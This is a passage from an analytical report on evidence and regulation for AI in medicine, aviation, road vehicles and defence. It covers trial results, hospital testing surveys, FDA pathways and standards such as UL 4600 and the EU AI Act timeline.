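| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so chance could easily explain the difference. ecancer overstated this by reporting that AI "reduces" the rate by 12%. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, so a result that was no worse would still have been useful.

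The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but sensitivity here can rise without a fall in interval cancers, because it is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. With AI, screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. If those estimates are right, most of the extra cancers would not have come to light before the next screening.

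Finding the extra cancers sooner may have made them easier to treat, or some might never have caused harm if left undetected. The European panel favours the first explanation because most of them were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That view is reasonable, but only longer follow-up can show whether it is right.

### Why TREWS does not prove that alerts save lives

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) monitors hospital records for signs of sepsis and prompts clinicians to confirm or dismiss each alert. In a prospective study of 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours (Azamfirei, Cehan and colleagues, 2026, *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*).

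Every patient in the comparison had an alert, but clinicians responded to some faster than others, and response time was not assigned at random. Clinicians may respond faster when the sepsis is easy to recognise, or when the ward is quiet and every patient gets better care.

Suppose, for example, that 10% of patients with straightforward sepsis and 25% of those with complicated illnesses die, however quickly anyone responds. If 72% of the patients with prompt confirmation are straightforward cases, 14.2% of that group die. If only 50% of the other patients are straightforward cases, 17.5% of that group die. The death rates would differ by 3.3 percentage points even though the alerts saved nobody. The researchers adjusted for differences between patients, but they could not adjust for anything the records left out.

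*Transforming sepsis management* (Papareddy, Jessurun Lobo and colleagues, 2025) adds that the study had no group without TREWS and left out false detections and patients who were already receiving antibiotics. Only about 27% of the system's alerts were correct, so these exclusions removed the patients most likely to receive unnecessary treatment. Yet the review also says that TREWS "demonstrated mortality benefit", a stronger claim than the study's design supports.

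The result is still encouraging, because earlier treatment is a plausible way to save lives. Hospitals could test this by randomly showing or hiding the alerts, as MetroHealth did with Epic's warnings. Randomising whole wards might work better, since a nurse who sees alerts for one patient may become more watchful with the next.

### What trials cost and how long their results last

The mammography trial enrolled its first woman in April 2021, and its main result appeared in January 2026. The trial used version 1.7 of the software, but newer versions existed by then. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared version 1.7 with version 2.1 on past Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers.

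The new version is probably at least as good, since two radiologists would read more of the cancers. But the radiologists in the trial worked with the old version, and they might respond differently to the new scores. Freezing a model for five years would avoid this problem but would withhold improvements from patients.

Money and time are also obstacles. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that testing on the X-62A takes too much of both to support the Air Force's plan for more than a thousand uncrewed combat aircraft. In medicine, a study reported by HealthDay (2026) found that only 2.5% of 1,357 AI devices on the US market had links to registered prospective trials.

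Results from one site may also not hold at another. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, by Han, Acosta and colleagues, found that 70 of 86 trials reported a positive main result, but most took place at a single centre. The Swedish result is hard to apply in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to save.

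Hospitals can use silent trials to check an update or a new site without repeating a five-year trial. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) recommend silent trials to gather local evidence, and these can be fairly quick. The kidney model's first one took five months. A hospital could run a new version silently beside the old one and compare their alarms on the same patients. If the new version flags many more patients, or different ones, the hospital has good reason to study how its staff respond before switching.

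## Surveys, audits and rules: what is required and what is done

No general US federal rule obliges a hospital to run a silent trial, or any other accuracy test, before it switches on a predictive model. Other sectors have stricter rules on paper, but many of them are voluntary, unfinished or delayed. These are the main ones as of early December 2026:

| Rule | Legal force | Date | When evidence is due |
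|---|---|---|---|
| FDA review of medical devices | Law | In force | Before sale |
| FDA guidance on AI devices | Advice, still a draft | January 2025 | With the application to sell |
| EASA proposal on AI trustworthiness | None yet | November 2025 | During development, before approval |
| ED-324/ARP6983, for aviation | Industry standard, still a draft | Due 31 December 2026 | From the first hazard assessment |
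| UL 4600, for self-driving vehicles | Voluntary | 2020, third edition 2023 | Before release, then updated in use |
| ISO/PAS 8800, for AI in road vehicles | Voluntary | December 2024 | From requirements to operation |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, for fully automated vehicles | Law | August 2022 | Before approval of the vehicle type |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Law, not yet fully in effect | May 2024 | Before authorisation |
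| US Directive 3000.09, for autonomous weapons | Binds the Pentagon, which can waive some reviews | 2012, revised January 2023 | Before development and again before use |
| UK JSP 936, for military AI | Binds the Ministry of Defence | November 2024 | Throughout the system's life |
| European Defence Agency guidance | Advice | May 2025 | At each of ten steps |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Law, delayed | December 2027 and August 2028 | Before sale or use |

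### Medical devices and the FDA

A company can bring a medical device to the US market by three main routes. The 510(k) route relies on similarity to a device already on sale, De Novo is for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk, and premarket approval, the most demanding, is for high-risk devices. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorisations of AI devices up to June 2026. Of these, 1,553 (96.2%) came through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval.

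Each De Novo review can affect many later devices because it creates a category that they can join through 510(k), and the FDA can attach testing requirements to that category. Alshahrani found that 22 of the 40 reviews had already led to 181 further clearances.

The FDA set out what it would like to see from AI devices in FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). Its main recommendations on data are:

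- Test data should generally come from different clinical sites than the development data, and developers should not have access to them.
- One test site is generally not enough. Three sites in different parts of the United States may be.
- The company should report results for subgroups, such as age and sex.
- It should explain how it decided which patients really had the condition, and how uncertain that decision is.

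Some of these would have helped in cases that went wrong. If Epic had followed the last one, it would have explained that its first sepsis model used billing codes to define sepsis. Images from other hospitals might have exposed the kidney model's dependence on one file format, but only if those hospitals stored their images differently.

The FDA states that "should" in its guidance means recommended, not required, and that a company can take another approach that satisfies the law. The guidance is still a draft. In October 2026 the agency made finishing it a priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). For devices that use generative AI, the agency has only asked for public comments on a discussion paper (FDA, 2026).

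The FDA recommends managing risk over a device's whole life, but it normally sees the evidence late, when the company applies to sell a finished product and a gap in the training data is expensive to fix. Companies can ask for feedback earlier, and the FDA encourages this for new technology or unusual test methods, but doesn't require it.

Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a company can describe in its application how it expects to change the model later and how it will test each change. If the FDA agrees, the company can make those changes without a new application. The company therefore has to choose its tests and pass marks before it knows how the new version will perform, which makes it harder to relax a limit after a disappointing result.

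### What device makers report

Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, read the public records of 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. The records mentioned a study of clinical performance for 505 of the devices (55.9%). For 218 (24.1%), they stated that the company had done no such study, and for the other 180 they were unclear.

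Even where a study existed, the records often omitted basic details. Of the 505 studies, 193 used past data, 41 were prospective without randomisation and 12 were randomised. The records gave no design for the remaining 259. Only 29% reported results by sex, 23% by age and 36% the device's sensitivity.

These figures can't show whether companies follow the draft guidance, because the FDA published it after the period the study covers. They may also make practice look worse than it was, because the FDA sees more than it publishes and software that removes noise from a scan may need only laboratory tests. Still, a hospital deciding whether to buy a device must rely largely on public information, and for nearly half of these devices the public records did not mention a clinical study.

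### Software that the FDA does not review

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that in 2016 Congress changed the definition of a medical device to exclude some software that advises clinicians. One condition of the exemption is that clinicians can check the basis of a recommendation for themselves. In 2022 the FDA took the position that software that gives a risk score for a specific disease did not qualify.

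The agency relaxed that position in January 2026 without first asking for public comment. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) explains that the FDA still doesn't say such scores are exempt, but now chooses not to regulate some of them. One of the FDA's examples is a score that predicts cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicted an event in the next 24 hours, it would need review. The FDA has not said where the line falls between these two cases.

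The distinction makes some sense, because a clinician has more time to question a long-term prediction, but an error in such a prediction also takes longer to discover. Gonzalez and Newberger, who generally welcome lighter rules for low-risk software, warn that risk scores may endanger patients if nobody has validated them properly.

Epic's first sepsis model reached hundreds of hospitals without FDA clearance, although sepsis alerts are urgent and so would seem to need FDA review. When the FDA has not reviewed a model, the hospital's own test may be the only independent check before staff start to rely on it.

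### How many hospitals test their models

Paige Nong, a health policy researcher at the University of Minnesota, and four colleagues used a 2023 American Hospital Association survey to find out how often hospitals test their predictive models. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2025), about 65% of hospitals used such models. Of these hospitals, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias, such as a higher rate of false alarms for one racial group.

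The US health department then published much higher figures for 2024. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reported that 82% of hospitals with predictive models tested them for accuracy and 74% for bias. Most of the apparent one-year increase in testing comes from how the researchers counted.

The survey asked each hospital what share of its models it had evaluated on its own data. The possible answers were all, most, some, few, none and "don't know". A hospital that had tested one model out of twenty therefore counts towards the 82%. Chang and colleagues also give the share that had tested all or most of their models:

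| Hospitals that use predictive models | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested any for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Tested all or most for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested any for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Tested all or most for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Monitored or evaluated any after introducing them | Not asked | 79% |
| Monitored or evaluated all or most after introducing them | Not asked | 58% |

Nong's 61% and 44% probably use the "all or most" cut-off, since they are close to the 2023 figures for it. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, a later study based on the same kind of question, uses that cut-off explicitly. The fair comparison therefore uses it too, and shows a rise from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias. Few additional hospitals began testing, but more hospitals now test all or most of what they use.

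### Why the survey may flatter hospitals

The hospitals reported these answers themselves, usually through the chief information officer, and nobody checked them. In 2024, 15% answered "don't know" about accuracy and 21% about bias. Excluding these and the hospitals that had tested at least one model leaves about 3% that said they had tested none for accuracy and 5% for bias. Some of the unsure respondents probably work at hospitals that do no testing.

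The question on accuracy also did not cover when the hospital did the test. A hospital that checked a model two years after switching it on could give the same answer as one that ran a silent trial first, so the 71% does not measure early testing. The survey also did not ask how many patients the test covered, what it found, or whether the hospital changed anything as a result, so comparing alerts with twenty patient charts counts as an evaluation, as does running a five-month trial.

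Some of the models in the survey aren't safety-critical, such as tools for billing and scheduling. The share of hospitals using models for billing rose from 36% to 61% in a year. So a hospital could have tested most of its models without testing the one that warns of sepsis.

Only 51% of hospitals responded to the survey in 2024, down from 58% the year before. Chang and colleagues gave more weight to kinds of hospital that responded less often, such as those of a certain size or region, but this can't correct for differences in diligence between otherwise similar hospitals. For example, if hospitals that didn't respond were half as likely to test their models for accuracy as those that did, the true share of hospitals testing for accuracy would be about 54%, not 71%.

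The gap between rich and poor hospitals is probably the most reliable finding, because misreporting could produce it only if the two groups differed greatly in honesty. In 2024, 76% of hospitals that belonged to a larger group had tested all or most models for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent hospitals, and the gap had grown from 22 percentage points in 2023 to 35. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals that build their own models also test more often. This is presumably because building and testing require similar skills.

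This is the wrong way round for safety, because hospitals with fewer resources have the most to learn from a local test. In the University of Minnesota's *Hospital use of AI tools analyzed for accuracy and biases*, Nong points out that these hospitals buy ready-made models, which may not suit their patients.

The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists reasons that Nong and her colleagues suggest for skipping such tests, including cost, a lack of skills and a belief that nobody requires them. It also describes a local check at the University of California, San Francisco, where clinicians found that a scheduling tool predicted missed appointments from characteristics such as ethnicity and body mass index, then double-booked those slots. If both patients turned up, each got less of the clinician's time. The hospital group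 decided to offer flexible appointments, video visits and help with transport instead.

### Aviation's unfinished rules

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules for AI on 10 November 2025 (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). They cover assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. EASA wrote them in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, but intends them to become a framework for other uses of AI in aviation.

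The proposal has no legal force yet. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will have to adapt the general rules to individual parts of aviation.

The third issue of EASA's concept paper (EASA, 2026), which was open for comment until 12 August, extends its technical guidance to systems that operate with a remote human or none at all. It also adds reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The guidance is exploratory and goes well beyond what the proposed rules cover.

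The industry standard that would supply much of the detail is late. In August 2025, the committee behind SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) was working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026 and a committee meeting on 7 December. Worked examples of how to apply it, once planned for spring 2026, are now due in mid-2027. Companies cannot yet follow the standard with confidence from the first design stage.

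Its first edition will also be limited to models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use, and it will leave out human factors and information security. Before using the standard, engineers must assess what would happen if the function failed. They cannot use it if the effects call for an assurance level above C, the level for failures with major but not hazardous or catastrophic effects.

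This limit is a sensible response to the statistical problem of rare failures. Developers cannot show that a neural network fails less than once in a billion hours, so the committee keeps such networks out of functions that require this. As a result, designers may have to give a network a smaller role after an assessment made before any training.

The committee's presentation includes a less convincing principle, that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". It holds only if the thresholds limit persistent errors as well as the average error rate, because a detector's errors can cluster.

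There is little practice to compare with these requirements. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected the first European approvals to be for systems that warn pilots they may run off the end of a runway, followed by systems that detect other traffic. Nobody can say how well applicants meet the requirements, or how strictly EASA applies them, until regulators have approved several systems.

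### Road vehicles

US carmakers certify their own vehicles. No federal safety standard tests how well an automated system drives, and a company needs no federal approval to put one on the road if the vehicle meets the ordinary standards. The federal regulator can investigate afterwards and press for a recall, as it did over how Waymo's cars behaved around school buses. Some states, including California, require permits.

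The federal government has instead invited developers to publish voluntary safety assessments. Only 16 developers had published one by November 2019, when accident investigators reported on the Tempe crash and recommended making the assessments compulsory. In January 2025 the regulator proposed another voluntary programme, in which independent assessors would look at a company's safety case.

Two voluntary standards describe what such a case should contain. UL 4600, first published two years after the Tempe crash, lists topics that developers of self-driving vehicles must address or explain why they left out. It calls for independent assessment and for measures that show whether the assumptions in the safety case still hold once the vehicle is in use. It does not set a pass mark for driving performance. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI components in road vehicles generally. Under it, developers derive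 a component's safety requirements from those of the vehicle, set requirements for its data, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full international standard.

European law goes further by requiring a manufacturer, under Regulation 2022/1426, to document its safety analysis, pass an audit of how it manages safety, and test the vehicle before an authority approves the type. The regulation gives an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. To demonstrate this at 95% confidence by driving alone, developers would need about 30 million hours without a death, which they could not complete before release. Approvals were at first limited to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year, and that many vehicles would need more than two years to accumulate those hours, even driving day and night.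 The authority therefore has to judge whether simulations, track tests and the safety analysis together justify a claim to meet the target.

The UN forum that writes international vehicle rules took a similar approach in June 2024, when it adopted guidelines that combine a safety case, an audit of the company, physical tests and monitoring in use. It adopted them as the basis for a global regulation it planned to adopt in 2026. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act requires the government to set safety principles under which self-driving vehicles would be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government expects the Act to take full effect in the second half of 2027.

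That is a higher standard than matching the average driver, and it is harder to measure because crash records don't show which drivers were careful and competent.

There is less evidence about whether road-vehicle developers follow the voluntary standards than there is for hospitals. No comparable survey appears to exist, and companies tend to publish outlines of their safety cases without the detailed test results. An outline can show that a company considered pedestrians outside crosswalks, but not how often its software failed to recognise them.

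### Military rules and audits

US Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, and further testing if the system later changes, for example through machine learning. Senior officials review many of these weapons before formal development and again before use. The directive is one of the few rules in the table that require an assessment before development starts.

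The directive has two important gaps. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. Because the directive covers weapons, it also does not require those reviews for software such as Project Maven's, which identifies possible targets for human analysts, even though an error in that software can contribute to a strike on the wrong building.

Later US policy has put more weight on speed. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing by about half. In his AI strategy of January 2026, he directed the department to make the newest commercial models available within 30 days of their public release and created a board that can waive requirements not set by law. He argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

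That argument resembles the case for releasing self-driving cars before they are nearly perfect, and it could be right for some uses. But in its model of early release, RAND assumed that measurements had already shown the cars to be safer than human drivers. Cutting the test office makes it harder to get equivalent measurements. The Pentagon can also change the weapons directive without a vote in Congress, because it is internal policy.

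Britain's JSP 936 covers military AI beyond weapons. Teams must assess risks throughout a system's life, and the riskiest projects need approval from more senior people, up to ministers. Each defence organisation must also name a senior officer responsible for its AI. Like the US directive, JSP 936 binds the ministry's own staff and is not a law that an outsider could easily enforce.

The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025) sets out the most detailed development sequence, with ten levels from first ideas to monitoring in use, each ending with a review and tests. Its working group warns that developers typically train and test models on only a few curated datasets, separately from the larger systems that will contain the models. The group gives no figures to support this expert judgment, but it is consistent with the accidents in which separate systems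 failed to work together.

Under this sequence, a team can also start early without testing everything at once. At the second level, the working group accepts rough code so that the team can run its first experiments quickly, and it discourages complete software testing until the code is organised and maintainable. But it wants the team to consider security and safe use by then, and to track every version of the code, model and data. By the fourth level, it expects developers to start building in features such as uncertainty estimates, so that they don't postpone them until acceptance tests or leave them out.

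However, the early reviews are not very independent. The head of the research laboratory or team usually leads the first review, and the panel for the second consists of the research team and technical reviewers from the military customer. People who know the work well are good at finding technical mistakes but are less likely to ask whether the project should continue.

Public audits suggest that practice has lagged behind these policies. A committee of the US National Academies found in 2023 that the Air Force had not developed a standard, repeatable process for testing AI systems. The same year, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance for buying AI. These audits examined whether procedures existed, not how often fielded systems made errors, and some of their findings may be out of date.

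Most of the evidence needed to assess military AI further is secret. The Pentagon's first AI inventory listed 685 projects in 2021, but left out classified ones. Outsiders generally cannot see test results, error rates in combat, or which systems passed a senior review and which received a waiver. An absence of reported failures is therefore very weak evidence that military AI is reliable. Some of this secrecy is justified, because an enemy who knew that a detector missed vehicles under wet vegetation would hide vehicles there. The armed forces could still publish the number of reviews, rejections and waivers each year without revealing any system's weaknesses.

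### The delay to the EU AI Act

The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems in its AI Act, the broadest binding law. The Act requires providers of these systems to manage risks, control data quality, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. These duties were to apply from August 2026 for listed uses, such as software that triages emergency patients, and from August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. An amendment in force since July 2026 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

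The delay affects the four sectors differently. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes. It leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own regulators, who have to take its requirements into account, as EASA has done in its proposal. The delay affects healthcare more directly, although existing European law on medical devices still applies.

Supporters of the delay had a reasonable argument, because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were not ready. A duty to be "appropriately" accurate is hard to meet or enforce when nobody has said what is appropriate for a triage system. But people will use some of these systems in the meantime, and a company that waits for the deadline to collect evidence will be too late to measure its product early, because it will already have designed it.

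### What agreement among rule-makers is worth

Rule-makers in all four sectors ask for similar things. They want developers to start from the possible harm, state the conditions of use, test on data or in situations not used to tune the system, and keep monitoring afterwards. This agreement is good evidence that experienced engineers, regulators and clinicians think assessment should begin before release, and in aviation and defence before training. Their opinion deserves some weight because many of them have seen systems fail.

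Their agreement, though, is weaker evidence than several independent findings would be. The FDA aligned its draft with existing software standards where it could, EASA based its proposal on the AI Act, and the same companies and agencies send people to many of the committees. If an early committee had overestimated the value of a measure, later ones could easily have copied the mistake.

No rule in the table comes with evidence that systems developed under it fail less often. Most are too new for such evidence to exist, and companies that adopt a voluntary standard early are probably more careful than others anyway.

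The hospital surveys suggest a practical way to get such evidence. Nong has proposed regional centres to help hospitals with fewer resources test their models, like the centres that once helped them introduce electronic records. If a government could not afford to help every hospital at once, it could choose the first few hundred by lottery. Researchers could compare missed cases, false alarms and delays in treatment between hospitals that got help and those still waiting. This would test the effect of local evaluation, not of early design work, but it would be much better evidence than survey answers.

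### When compliance replaces judgement

Critics of detailed rules worry that developers will complete the required checks and stop thinking. The people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case, for example, treated it largely as paperwork. A medical device company could likewise follow the FDA's suggestion of three sites by choosing hospitals in three distant states that all use the same make of scanner, and learn nothing about how the model handles images from other makes.

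A rule can also lead people to assume wrongly that somebody else has checked a system. A hospital may assume that the FDA has reviewed a model sold by a large health-records company, while the company may assume that the hospital will test it locally.

But the absence of rules doesn't guarantee good judgement. No federal rule made Uber submit its driving software for approval before the Tempe crash, and the software did not account for jaywalkers. Hospitals that skip testing because they think it isn't required might well start if it were. The Patriot exercises suggest that people can also carry out tests, understand the results and still not act on them. A rule that only requires testing would not have helped there.

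UL 4600 is an attempt at a compromise, since developers can leave out a listed topic if they justify the omission to an independent assessor. This leaves some room for judgement but makes the process depend heavily on the assessor's skill. An assessor who knows only the list will accept a complete answer to every item without asking which pedestrians, scanners or weather conditions are missing from it.
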